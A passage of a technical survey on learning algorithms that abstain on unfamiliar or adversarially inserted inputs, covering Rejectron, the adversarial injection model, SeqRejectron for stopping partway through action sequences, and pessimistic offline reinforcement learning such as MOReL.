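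A developer can rerun the algorithm on a fresh batch after each change. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to cover several known environments at once by mixing their unlabelled inputs with some from training. For *k* environments, the error target must be *k* + 1 times as strict, which requires about (*k* + 1)² times as much data at the √(*d*/*n*) rate.

Neither remedy fully solves the problem for an agent, because its own actions change which states it encounters. The batch from the new kitchen might show cups that a person filled, but how full the robot's cups are depends on when the robot stopped pouring. A sequential version of Rejectron has to handle states that the agent's own policy produces.

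## Abstaining when an adversary inserts inputs into a stream

Rejectron examines a whole batch of deployment inputs before it decides which to refuse, but an agent usually has to respond to each input as it arrives. Surbhi Goel, Steve Hanneke, Shay Moran and Abhishek Shetty modeled this situation in the 2023 paper *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In their model, an adversary may insert any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones, and the learner never finds out which ones were inserted.

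### The adversarial injection model

At the start, the adversary fixes a distribution of ordinary inputs and picks the true rule from the hypothesis class. Each of the *T* rounds then goes as follows:

1. The adversary decides whether to insert an input. It must decide before it sees the ordinary input that would otherwise arrive.
2. If it inserts one, it may pick any input at all. Otherwise, the input is a fresh random draw from the ordinary distribution.
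3. The learner sees the input and either answers or outputs ⊥.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The label is correct even for inserted inputs. For example, an adversary may put a strange cup in front of the coffee robot but cannot falsify the label for whether to pour.

Mistakes count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only in rounds where the adversary did not insert the input. The learner can count its mistakes but not its false abstentions, because it doesn't know which inputs the adversary inserted.

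In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Moïse Blanchard and four co-authors give an example from computing. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, but a wrong guess wastes effort. Waiting instead of guessing gives up a possible speed-up on an ordinary program. On an attacker's input, waiting adds no delay, because a processor that never guessed would have waited too.

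### Between random and adversarial data

The injection model lies between random data, where a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, and fully adversarial data, where a learner that must always answer can make unlimited mistakes even on thresholds. The adversary can insert as many inputs as it likes, but the learner can abstain on them without penalty.

For thresholds, the disagreement rule makes no mistakes, and its expected number of false abstentions is at most about 2 log *T*, or 28 in a million rounds. Suppose *n* ordinary cups have arrived so far. The latest one can fall in the undecided gap only if it is closer to the true limit than every other ordinary cup on its side. At most two of the *n* cups can be that close, and each cup is equally likely to have come last, so the probability is at most 2/*n*. Adding these probabilities over the rounds gives the logarithm. Inserted cups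 can't raise the probability, because their correct labels can only narrow the gap.

The same abstention rule refuses every new level when the robot's instruction is to "stop only at fill levels between *a* and *b*". For such instructions, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues suggest answering when the nearest known levels on both sides have the same label, and abstaining otherwise. The robot then pours at any new level between two neighbouring "pour" levels. If this is wrong, it has found a level inside the interval, so it makes at most one such mistake. The number of false abstentions again grows only like log *T*.

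### Shattering probability

Extending this to other classes requires a measure of how much the learner still has to learn about ordinary inputs. A version space *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a hypothesis for every way of labelling them. The *shattering probability* ρₖ is the probability that the version space shatters *k* random ordinary inputs. So ρ₁ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, and ρₖ is zero when *k* is larger than the VC dimension *d*.

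Suppose the robot has seen cups at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 percent, all labelled "pour", and ordinary cups are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A small interval of "stop" levels could still fit around any new level, so ρ₁ is still 1, as it was before the robot saw any cups. But two new levels can both be "stop" levels only if they lie in the same one of the 100 gaps, so ρ₂ has fallen to 0.01.

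The 2023 algorithm tracks one of these probabilities at a time, starting with ρ at *k* = *d* and moving down. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues improved on it by combining all of them in a single *potential*:

Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^*d* ρ_*d*.

The designer picks β, and a larger value leads to more mistakes and fewer false abstentions. For the robot with 99 demonstrations and β = 1,000, the potential is 1 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,001.

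### An algorithm for a known distribution

If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can compute the potential exactly. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the whole hypothesis class as the version space.
2. When an input arrives, compute what the potential would be if its label were 0, and what it would be if its label were 1.
3. If both values are more than three quarters of the current potential, abstain.
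4. Otherwise, answer with the label that has the larger potential.
5. After a mistake, delete the hypotheses that gave the wrong answer.

Suppose a cup arrives 50.5 percent full. If the right action is "pour", the potential barely changes, from 11,001 to 10,951. If it is "stop", the interval must lie between 50 and 51 percent, and the potential drops to 61. Only the value for "pour" is above three quarters of 11,001, so the robot pours. If that turns out to be wrong, the robot has learned where the interval is to within one percentage point.

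The algorithm abstains when it would learn little about ordinary inputs from either label. Suppose a robot knows that it may push aside objects under 600 grams but doesn't know whether glass is an exception, and none of its ordinary objects are glass. Its two remaining rules agree on every ordinary object, so the potential is 1. When someone puts a light glass vase on the table, the potential would still be 1 under either label, so the robot abstains. This is the desired behaviour outside the training support.

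The algorithm abstains much less readily when the uncertainty also concerns ordinary inputs. For thresholds, the formula implies that it abstains only once the undecided gap contains less than a fraction 1/β of ordinary inputs. If the gap runs from 60 to 80 percent and contains a fifth of the ordinary cups, a robot with β = 1,000 guesses at every level in the gap, while the disagreement rule would abstain.

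#### Why the bounds hold

The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^*d*, and it can't fall below 1 while the true rule is in the version space. The learner picks the label with the larger potential, so a mistake leaves it with the smaller one, which is at most three quarters of the previous value. This can happen at most

*d* log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

times. The limit applies to every run, whatever the adversary inserts and however it reacts to the learner.

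The bound on false abstentions comes instead from adding the potentials under the two labels. The sum is at most the current potential plus the extra contribution of sets of inputs that count twice, which are those the version space can shatter together with the new input. When the learner abstains, both potentials are above three quarters of the current one, so the extra contribution must exceed half of the current potential. A set of *k* inputs plus the new one is a set of *k* + 1 inputs, which the formula weights β times as heavily. For a random ordinary input, the extra contribution therefore averages at most 1/β of the current potential, and it exceeds half with probability at most 2/β. Over *T* rounds, the expected number of false abstentions is at most 2*T*/β.

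For a class with *d* = 10 and a million rounds, setting β = *T* gives at most about 480 mistakes and an expected 2 false abstentions. Setting β = 1,000 lowers the mistake bound to about 240 but raises the expected false abstentions to 2,000. Each doubling of β halves the expected false abstentions and raises the mistake bound by 24. The 2023 algorithm's bounds for the same case are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 false abstentions.

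These numbers depend on exact knowledge of the ordinary distribution. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) point out that naively estimating the quantities the 2023 algorithm uses would require a sample size on the order of *T* raised to a multiple of *d*. With *T* = 1,000,000 and *d* = 10, even *T*^*d* is 10⁶⁰. Computing the potential would also typically take time exponential in *d*.

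### When the distribution is unknown

Without that knowledge, a learner has to work from a history that mixes ordinary and inserted inputs. Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that this makes the problem much harder. Even for a class of VC dimension 1, every learner's expected total of mistakes and false abstentions is on the order of √*T* in the worst case.

The proof uses a tree in which a hidden path runs down from the root. The learner must say whether each point it sees lies on the path. With a million rounds, every fork has 1,000 branches, and the rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the learner sees random branches of one fork on the path, and only one of that fork's branches continues the path. The adversary picks one block at random to hold the ordinary inputs and inserts the inputs in all the others, but the blocks look exactly alike.

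An abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. Until the right branch has appeared, the best guess, "not on the path", has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Neither option is clearly better, and over a million rounds the expected errors total on the order of 1,000. A learner that knew the distribution would recognise the ordinary block and could abstain on everything else without penalty.

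Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended this to a trade-off with explicit constants. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces either *T*^α/32 expected mistakes or *T*^(1−α)/2 expected false abstentions. Over a million rounds, a learner that keeps its expected mistakes below 48 may have to accept more than 300 expected false abstentions. If the learner knows the distribution, the algorithm above makes at most about 48 mistakes for such a class and 2 expected false abstentions.

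The same paper, also from February 2026, gave the first algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension *d*. It combines many learners, each treating a different selection of past inputs as ordinary. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes *T*^(3α) mistakes and *d*²*T*^(1−α) false abstentions, for α up to 1/3. The powers of *T* are equal when α is 1/4, where each is *T*^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million rounds.

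#### The matching trade-off

The November paper closed the gap between these upper and lower bounds. This first required dealing with a weakness of ordinary estimates. Suppose the robot estimates ρ₁ by leaving out each past cup in turn and checking whether the others settle its label. If an adversary inserts 10,000 identical cups, each copy's label follows from the other copies. The estimate then falls almost to zero, although the robot knows no more about ordinary cups than before.

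Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues add up the weights of the undecided sets in the history instead of estimating what share of sets is undecided, because copies can't dilute a sum. They also give older inputs more weight, which makes the learner more likely to settle old uncertainties first and removes a logarithmic factor from the bound. The rest of the procedure is the same, including the three-quarters threshold.

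The resulting learner makes on the order of *T*^α mistakes and *d*·*T*^(1−α) false abstentions, for any α from 0 up to but not including 1. For *d* = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the options include:

| α | Mistakes | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 316,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.58 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 316 |

In every row, the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of false abstentions is about *dT*. At 480 mistakes, the trade-off gives about 21,000 false abstentions, compared with 2 when the distribution is known.

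The paper also proves a lower bound that grows at the same rate in *T* and *d*, so no learner can do better by more than a constant factor, but that constant is large. The explicit lower bound on the combined total is √(*dT*)/1024, which is only about 3 in this example, so the theorem doesn't rule out a much better algorithm at a given size.

#### Adversaries that react to the learner

These results for an unknown distribution assume an *oblivious* adversary, which decides in advance which inputs to insert and when. An *adaptive* adversary can base its insertions on the learner's earlier answers and the ordinary inputs so far. The distinction matters for agents because people and other systems react to what an agent does.

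The proof for oblivious adversaries relies on reordering the ordinary inputs while keeping the inserted ones in place. This argument fails for an adaptive adversary, which could have inserted different inputs if the order had been different. For this case, the November paper covers only classes that also have a finite *reduction dimension*, such as linear classifiers. For linear classifiers with *p* input variables, the bound on mistakes is *T*^α + *p*⁵ log⁵ *T*, up to a constant. With two variables and a million rounds, the second term alone is about 16 million, ignoring the constant. This is more than the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative at that scale.

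*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) takes another approach that also works against adaptive adversaries. It encloses each candidate rule between a stricter rule and a looser one that differ on few of the inputs seen so far. Each pair answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. The learner picks a pair at random in each round and gives less weight to pairs that have made mistakes. For linear classifiers with ten variables and correct labels, the formula with α = 0.25 gives about 5,300 mistakes and 76,000 false abstentions in a million rounds, ignoring constants. The method also covers neural networks whose units are either fully on or fully off. It is still an open question whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive adversaries when the distribution is unknown.

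#### Labels only after an answer

The model's fourth step assumes *full feedback*, in which the learner sees the correct label even after it abstains. This fits the processor example, since waiting reveals which way the program branches. But a robot that stops may never get feedback on what it should have done. With *censored feedback*, the learner sees a label only when it answers.

The known-distribution algorithm works here unchanged because it revises its version space only after mistakes. For an unknown distribution and an oblivious adversary, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues obtain the same trade-off up to constant factors, plus an extra term of order *d* log³ *T* in the false abstentions. Their learner keeps every input it has seen but uses labels only from its mistakes, and it periodically resets its version space.

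Unlike a knows-what-it-knows learner, this learner doesn't need anyone to supply the answer after it abstains, but it has to find out about each of its mistakes. A robot would probably detect that it had poured too much coffee, but it might not detect in time that it had given a patient the wrong drug.

### Fatal errors, wrong labels and endless refusals

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not how much harm each one does, as with other learners that may make a few mistakes. A designer who accepts 480 mistakes in a million rounds has no assurance that they will all be minor, so the bound gives no protection where a single error is fatal.

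Edelman and Goel contrast their model with *clean-label poisoning*, in which an attacker adds many correctly labelled examples to make a learner fail on one chosen input. Earlier work had shown that even linear classifiers in the plane cannot withstand this in general. Edelman and Goel nevertheless prove a bound of about *T*^(2/3) on total errors for that class in the injection model. Both results can hold because the bound counts only total errors, so an attacker who inserts thousands of inputs to cause one mistake raises the total by one.

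#### When labels can be wrong

All the bounds that assume realizability require correct labels. If a wrong label leads the robot to think it made a mistake, it deletes the true rule, and the potential no longer has to stay above 1. The argument that limits the number of mistakes then no longer holds.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies learning a threshold when each label is wrong with a fixed probability η below one half. The learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and abstains wherever the thresholds it has not ruled out disagree. It divides this region into three parts of equal probability and waits until it has enough labels in the middle part. It then discards thresholds that fit those labels much worse than the best one. With high probability, each round shrinks the region by at least a third.

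Over *T* rounds, the learner makes in expectation at most one more mistake than the true rule would, and its false abstentions grow like log² *T*, but with large constants. For a million rounds with 10 percent of labels wrong, Heinzler's formula allows about 28,000 false abstentions, compared with 28 for thresholds with perfect labels. The thesis also assumes that the adversary never inserts inputs from regions where ordinary inputs have zero probability, so its guarantees don't cover states outside the training support, which matter most here.

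Montasser also lets the adversary choose any labels, so the guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class. With α = 1/3, the learner makes on the order of *T*^(2/3) more mistakes than that rule and on the order of *T*^(2/3) false abstentions, ignoring factors that depend on the class. In a million rounds, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000, so if the best rule is wrong in 100,000 rounds, the learner may be wrong in about 110,000. A robot whose rules don't account for glass may therefore push over light vases as often as the best of those rules would.

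#### Refusals that the model doesn't count

A guarantee of two false abstentions in a million rounds still allows the agent to abstain on every inserted input, because those abstentions aren't counted. Someone who wants to stop the coffee robot could put a vase in its way every morning, and the known-distribution algorithm would abstain each time, because an abstention doesn't change its version space. A learner that uses the label after each abstention would stop abstaining on that vase, but for many classes an attacker can keep finding new inputs that are still undecided. In practice these abstentions have a downside, which depends on what the agent does when it abstains.

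The learner can't be certain of such an attack from its refusal rate either. A thousand refusals might all be false abstentions or all be correct responses to inserted inputs, and the learner never receives the information that would distinguish these cases.

Inputs that depend on the agent's own earlier actions are not independent draws from one distribution. The theorems can still cover these inputs if they count as insertions by an adaptive adversary, and the known-distribution algorithm's limit on mistakes still applies. But if most of the agent's states depend on its earlier actions, the limit on false abstentions applies to very few of its decisions.

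## Stopping partway through a sequence of actions

Making a cup of coffee may take a robot 100 small movements, and each one helps determine the state from which the next begins. A robot that learned from a person's demonstrations has data only on states that the person reached. After one wrong movement, the pot may be at an angle the person never used, where an error rate measured on the person's states no longer applies.

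### How errors compound

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal estimate of how the policy's errors add up over *H* steps. Suppose a robot errs with probability ε at each step until its first error, and every step from that error onward is lost. The first error comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1) and loses *H* − *t* + 1 steps. For small ε, the expected loss is about ε*H*²/2. With 100 steps and a 1 in 1,000 error rate, the robot loses about 5 steps on average, compared with an average of 0.1 errors in 100 unrelated predictions. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if the learner can query the expert during training.

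It helps to assume that the policy applies the same rule at every step, as a single neural network does. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse whole runs instead of single steps. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in 1 percent of runs has a chance of 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, of matching 2,000 recorded runs exactly. A policy that matches them all will therefore rarely depart from the expert, however many steps a run has. For a deterministic expert, the regret is at most on the order of *R* log|Π|/*n*, where Π is the policy class, *n* is the number of recorded runs and *R* is the largest possible total reward. The older analysis had an extra factor of *H*, the number of steps in a run. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with *H*, and the quadratic growth returns.

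This argument needs exact agreement with the expert, which is unrealistic when actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation can then exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when disturbances to the system die out by themselves. In the paper's construction, two different systems fit the demonstrations, and imitating the expert well in one destabilises the other. The result does not apply to some methods popular in robotics, such as committing to several actions at a time, and these did better in the paper's simulations. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from expert runs can avoid exponential growth in error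 in the worst case.

All these results assume the robot works in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. In a new kitchen, the robot can be in unfamiliar states from the first step, before it has made any error.

### The cost of checking each step separately

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel and colleagues study an expert who acts in both a training environment and a test environment. The two have the same states, actions and costs, but the same action may lead to different next states. The learner has two sets of data:

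- *m* labelled runs from the training environment, which show the expert's states and actions;
- *n* runs from the test environment, which show only the states.

Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows what good drivers saw but not how they turned the wheel.

Until the agent takes an action that the expert wouldn't have taken, its run has the same distribution as the expert's, so the expert's runs are useful for predicting what the agent will meet. The learner therefore doesn't need data on the states that follow a mistake, provided the agent stops before making one.

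A learner can apply Rejectron, the algorithm that refuses inputs on which rival classifiers disagree, separately at each of the *H* steps, but the failure probabilities then add up. If each step has a tolerance of *t* for errors and false abstentions, the agent may stop in up to 3*Ht* of training runs and make an undetected error in up to 2*Ht* of test runs. Keeping both totals near ε requires *t* on the order of ε/*H*. The amount of data Rejectron needs grows as 1/*t*², so the learner needs about *H*² log|Π|/ε² runs when the loss on a run is at most 1. A task with 100 steps would need 10,000 times as many runs as a task with one.

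### SeqRejectron

The algorithm of Goel and colleagues, *SeqRejectron*, removes this factor by checking whole stretches of a run. For deterministic policies, it works as follows:

1. Form the version space from the labelled runs.
2. Pick any policy in the version space as the *base policy*.
3. Use the state-only runs to choose a small set of *validators*, which are other policies from the version space.
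4. In deployment, follow the base policy. Before each action, check what every validator would do, and stop at the first disagreement.

In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, a policy that moves straight to the mug and a policy that goes around any other object choose the same movements on a table with only mugs and ingredients, so both are in the version space. If the first is the base policy and the second is a validator, the robot stops where the two would choose different movements, before its arm reaches the vase.

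Using the whole version space as validators would amount to the disagreement rule, which can stop far too often. A small set is enough, by an argument from game theory. In the game, a challenger picks a policy from the version space and a defender picks *K* validators. The challenger wins on a test run if its policy departs from the base policy before any validator does. The challenger's policy could be the expert's, and in that case the robot would make an undetected error.

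If the defender knows how the challenger randomises its choice, the defender can draw its *K* validators in the same way. All *K* + 1 policies are then random draws from the same source, so the challenger's is the first to depart with probability at most 1/(*K* + 1). By the minimax theorem, the defender also has a way of randomising that achieves the same bound without knowing the challenger's method. With 99 validators, the challenger wins on at most 1 percent of test runs on average, regardless of the number of steps, states or policies.

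The expert's own policy is in the version space, so it is one of the challenger's options, and the learner is protected against it without knowing which policy it is. SeqRejectron draws several validator sets and combines them to turn this result, which holds on average, into one that holds with high probability.

Finding good validators is itself a computational problem. Goel and colleagues simulate the game over many rounds, and the challenger shifts towards policies that the previous validators missed. For large classes, this requires a solver for *multiple-instance learning*, where a group of examples counts as positive if at least one member does. Here, the group is the first part of a run, and a positive member is a state where a policy disagrees with the base policy. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such solvers may not be available in practice. The step-by-step method can use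 more standard solvers but brings back the dependence on *H*.

### What the theorem promises

The agent must rarely stop in training (completeness) and must have low regret before it stops in the test environment (soundness). Let *C* be the largest possible total cost of a run, η a tolerance that the designer picks and *k* = ⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ the number of validator sets. Define

*Z* = (*k*⌈2/η⌉ + 1) log|Π| + log(5/δ).

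With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring a small term for approximate computation, SeqRejectron satisfies

- stopping rate in training ≤ *Z*/*m*;
- regret in the test environment ≤ *C* (η + √(2η*Z*/*n*) + 3*Z*/*n*).

The first bound holds because the base policy and all the validators matched the expert on every labelled run, so they will rarely differ from the expert, or from each other, on another run of the same kind. The second holds because the agent's cost can differ from the expert's only if the agent makes an undetected error before stopping, and then by at most *C*.

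With equal numbers of labelled and state-only runs, setting η = √(6*k* log|Π|/*n*) keeps both the stopping rate and the regret divided by *C* below 6η. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of runs needed therefore grows as log|Π|/ε² and does not depend on *H*. The dependence on ε is the best possible, since Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound applies even to a single-step task.

Suppose log|Π| = 50, which corresponds to about 5 × 10²¹ policies, and δ = 0.05, so *k* = 7. To limit both quantities to 5 percent, η must be 0.05/6, and the formula gives

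*n* = 6 × 7 × 50/η² ≈ 30 million

runs of each kind. The validator sets may then contain up to 1,680 policies in total. Choosing η directly from the two bounds reduces the requirement to about 0.8 million labelled and 6.7 million state-only runs, which is still far beyond what a person could demonstrate. The policy class in this example is also small. A network with a million 32-bit weights can have a log|Π| of about 22 million, for which the simpler formula gives more than 10 trillion runs. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem promises nothing useful with much less data.

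Whether the guarantee is horizon-free also depends on how costs arise. If the only cost is 1 for a crash that ends the run, then *C* = 1 however long the run is. If every step can cost up to 1, then *C* = *H*, and keeping the total regret below a fixed ε again takes about *H*² times as much data. The step-by-step method would then need about *H*⁴ times as much.

#### How often the agent stops in the new environment

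The rate of stopping in the test environment is at most *Z*/*m* plus the total variation distance between the expert's runs in the two environments. This distance is measured over whole runs, so it can be large even when individual states rarely change. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of involving something absent from training, then 63 percent of 100-step runs contain at least one such step. The distance is then at least 0.63, so the agent could stop in most runs without violating the bound.

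SeqRejectron can also miss rare dangers. If only one state-only run in a thousand includes a vase, the validators may all ignore vases, because the challenger gains very little by picking a policy that avoids them. A 5 percent limit on regret permits one run in 20 to end in the worst possible outcome.

### Experts who don't always do the same thing

Two stochastic policies may differ slightly at every step without any one difference being alarming. For this case, SeqRejectron adds up the differences along the run. It measures each one by the squared *Hellinger distance*, which for action probabilities *p* and *q* is

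1 − Σ√(*p*(*a*)*q*(*a*)),

summed over all actions *a*. The agent stops once the total for some validator exceeds a budget θ.

Suppose the base policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and a validator does so 60 percent of the time. The squared distance between their policies is about 0.005, so with a budget of θ = 0.1, the agent stops if it meets 20 such choices in a run. For deterministic policies, each agreement adds 0 and each disagreement adds 1, so any budget below 1 gives the original rule.

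The version space changes too, because a stochastic policy can't reproduce every recorded action with certainty. The space now contains the policies that give the recorded actions nearly as high a probability as the best-fitting policy does.

The general bound requires more labelled data than the one for deterministic policies. It grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many labelled runs, compared with four times as many for deterministic policies. Goel and colleagues also prove that any *proper* learner, meaning one whose base policy comes from the class, needs at least on the order of log|Π|/ε³ labelled examples. Their proof uses a task with a single step. The test states make up about 2ε of the training distribution, so an agent that may stop in only ε of training cases can refuse at most about half of these states. In each of the others, it has to learn which of two actions the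 expert prefers, by a margin on the order of ε. This takes about 1/ε² observations per state, and only about 2ε of the training data comes from these states, which gives 1/ε³ in total.

Nobody has yet shown whether the true exponent is 3 or 4 when the expert's behaviour makes costs vary a lot. Nor has anyone found an efficient way to use standard solvers to choose the validators for the stochastic rule.

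### When the expert is outside the class

If no policy in the class matches the expert exactly, the version space may be empty or contain no policy close to the expert's. Goel and colleagues therefore give a variant that lets validators disagree with the expert's recorded actions, at a penalty. Let Δ be the probability, in the worse of the two environments, that the best policy in the class departs from a deterministic expert at least once in a run. The stopping rate and the regret divided by *C* are on the order of √Δ, plus terms that shrink with more data.

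Because of the square root, even a small mismatch makes the bounds loose. With Δ = 1 percent and unlimited data, the explicit bounds allow a stopping rate and a normalised regret of about 60 percent each. Getting both below 6 percent requires Δ to be about 1 in 10,000. Δ covers whole runs, so a policy that differs from the expert on only 1 in 10,000 steps has a Δ of about 1 percent over 100 steps.

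A developer can't simply measure Δ. If every policy in the class ignores vases and the expert avoids a vase in 30 percent of test runs, then Δ is at least 0.3 and the guarantee is empty. As with Rejectron, the learner's data may not show the problem.

### Experiments with 30 demonstrations

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified SeqRejectron in five simulated environments: a pendulum the agent must swing upright, three Atari games and a two-legged walking robot. The base policy learned from 30 expert runs in the original environment, compared with 30 million in the worked example. Each run contained up to 2,000 steps, but the theorem counts whole runs because the steps within a run are not independent.

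They approximated the version space by training up to 100 networks separately and keeping the most accurate ones. In most environments, they used the game to pick three validators. They set the stopping budget so that the agent stopped in at most 5 of 100 fresh episodes from the original environment. When the agent stopped, the expert took over for the rest of the episode, and the handover itself carried no penalty.

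The table gives averages over eight runs, each with 100 episodes per environment. The third column shows how much the combined system closed the score gap between the base policy and the expert.

| Environment | Change at test time | Share of the gap recovered | Original episodes in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
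| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

These results show that a few validators can detect a large change while rarely stopping in familiar conditions. How much work the agent did itself remains unclear, because a system that handed over at the first step of every test episode would recover 100 percent of the gap. In Pendulum, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the base policy in 96 percent of test episodes.

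The game that selects the validators, which is central to the theorem, made a clear difference in only one of the five environments, Pendulum. There, at a stopping rate of 5 percent on original episodes, SeqRejectron left 0.2 percent of the gap, while validators picked at random from the same networks left 27 percent. In the other four, random validators did about as well as SeqRejectron, and so did an ensemble rule that stops when enough of the networks disagree with the base policy.

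How the researchers trained the validators mattered more. Networks that learn from the same demonstrations may all generalise in the same way, and then they never disagree. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, and validators trained only to copy the expert never stopped the agent. In BipedalWalker, validators trained only to copy recovered just 16 percent of the gap, compared with the 51 percent in the table for validators also trained to disagree with the base policy on the state-only test runs. In Space Invaders, the cumulative rule recovered 68 percent of the gap with stops in 5 percent of original episodes, compared with 4 percent when the same validators only counted differences in the most likely action.

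Training the networks to disagree weakens the link to the theorem. In six of the eight Space Invaders runs, none of the 25 networks fitted the demonstrations closely enough to belong to the theorem's version space, but the researchers still used all 25.

Agents sometimes stopped too late or not at all. With milder changes to BipedalWalker, such as wind or a smaller loss of torque, the system recovered only 11 to 14 percent of the gap. After a single shove at the start of an episode, it recovered nothing, because the later states looked like those in training. In Space Invaders, with an expert that always took its preferred action, a late handover led to a worse score than letting the base policy continue, because the agent had already reached a position from which even the expert did badly.

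### Planning around unknown states

An agent that waits until it reaches an unfamiliar state to decide whether to abstain may be too late to stop safely. A self-driving car that detects unfamiliar ice halfway across a bridge would have done better to take another road. *Offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, offers a way to plan such detours in advance.

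The optimism of R-max would be harmful here because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent with fixed data can't correct its overestimates of unknown actions before deployment. Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of an action when there is little data about it. Suppose the records contain 1,000 attempts at carrying a cup by its handle, with an average reward of 0.8, and two attempts at carrying it by the rim, with an average of 1. An agent that compares averages picks the rim, but a pessimistic agent picks the handle because it compares the lower ends of the confidence intervals.

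A pessimistic learner also needs less data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that such a learner can compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if it covers other policies badly. Without pessimism, a bad policy that the data hardly covers may look best by chance.

#### MOReL

An early method, by Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, applies pessimism to whole plans:

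1. Use the records to learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Build a detector that marks a state-action pair as "known" only if the model's prediction there is guaranteed to be accurate to within α, in total variation distance.
3. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.
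4. Find a policy that does well in the changed model.

The agent then avoids unknown pairs for the same reason it avoids any other bad outcome, and it can plan around them many steps ahead. If the records include no examples of glass near the cupboard but many of open counter, the robot plans a route across the counter.

The main theorem compares a policy's value in the pessimistic model with its true value. Let rewards lie between −*R* and *R*, and let each step count for γ times as much as the one before. If the agent knows the distribution of starting states, then for every policy

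value in the pessimistic model ≤ true value + 2γ*R*α/(1 − γ)².

If α is small enough, a policy that does well in the model must therefore do nearly as well in reality. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, total values lie between −100 and 100, and the error term is 19,800 × α. This term stays below 1 only if the model is accurate to within about 0.00005 at every known pair.

A second bound limits how much worse the agent's policy can be than the best possible one. Besides terms for errors in planning and in the model, it contains the average of

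2*R*γ^*T*/(1 − γ),

where *T* is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. If this happens at step 500, the term is about 1.3 in the same example. At step 100 it is about 73, so the agent may lose much of the achievable reward by staying in familiar territory. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the records can do much better.

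In experiments, MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and data set, compared with five for the next best method. Planning in the learned model without a HALT state often worked well at first, but performance could collapse as training continued, because the planner began choosing actions whose predicted results were better than the real ones.

#### The detector

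The value guarantee holds only if the model is accurate on every pair marked "known". Kidambi and colleagues can't check this in practice, so they train four networks and mark a pair as unknown when the largest disagreement between any two exceeds a tuned threshold. But four networks that are wrong in the same way will agree, just as all the rules in a version space can agree when the true rule is not among them. Planning increases this risk because the planner searches for high-value actions and may find pairs the detector wrongly marked as known.

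Recent tests suggest that disagreement helps predict errors, but less well further ahead. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) measured how well disagreement ranked the errors of a model that predicts physical scenes. One step ahead, on data like the training data, the rank correlation was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For predictions 11 to 15 steps ahead, it was about 0.2. Disagreement and error both grow with the number of steps, so when the researchers pooled all steps, counting steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. A planner looking 15 steps ahead therefore gets a much weaker warning of errors than one-step tests suggest.

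Setting the threshold is difficult too. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the typical size of the disagreement depends on the task and rescales it with conformal methods. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) points out that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalty-based methods perform and generalise worse.

The size of the penalty also matters. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a stronger penalty brought predicted rewards closer to the simulator's but also lowered them. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's construction but gives the final state a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. A reward of 0 discourages the agent from entering unknown regions only if the agent expects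 positive rewards elsewhere. For example, an agent that loses a point for every second a task takes would prefer the final state to a long task.

#### Doing without pessimism

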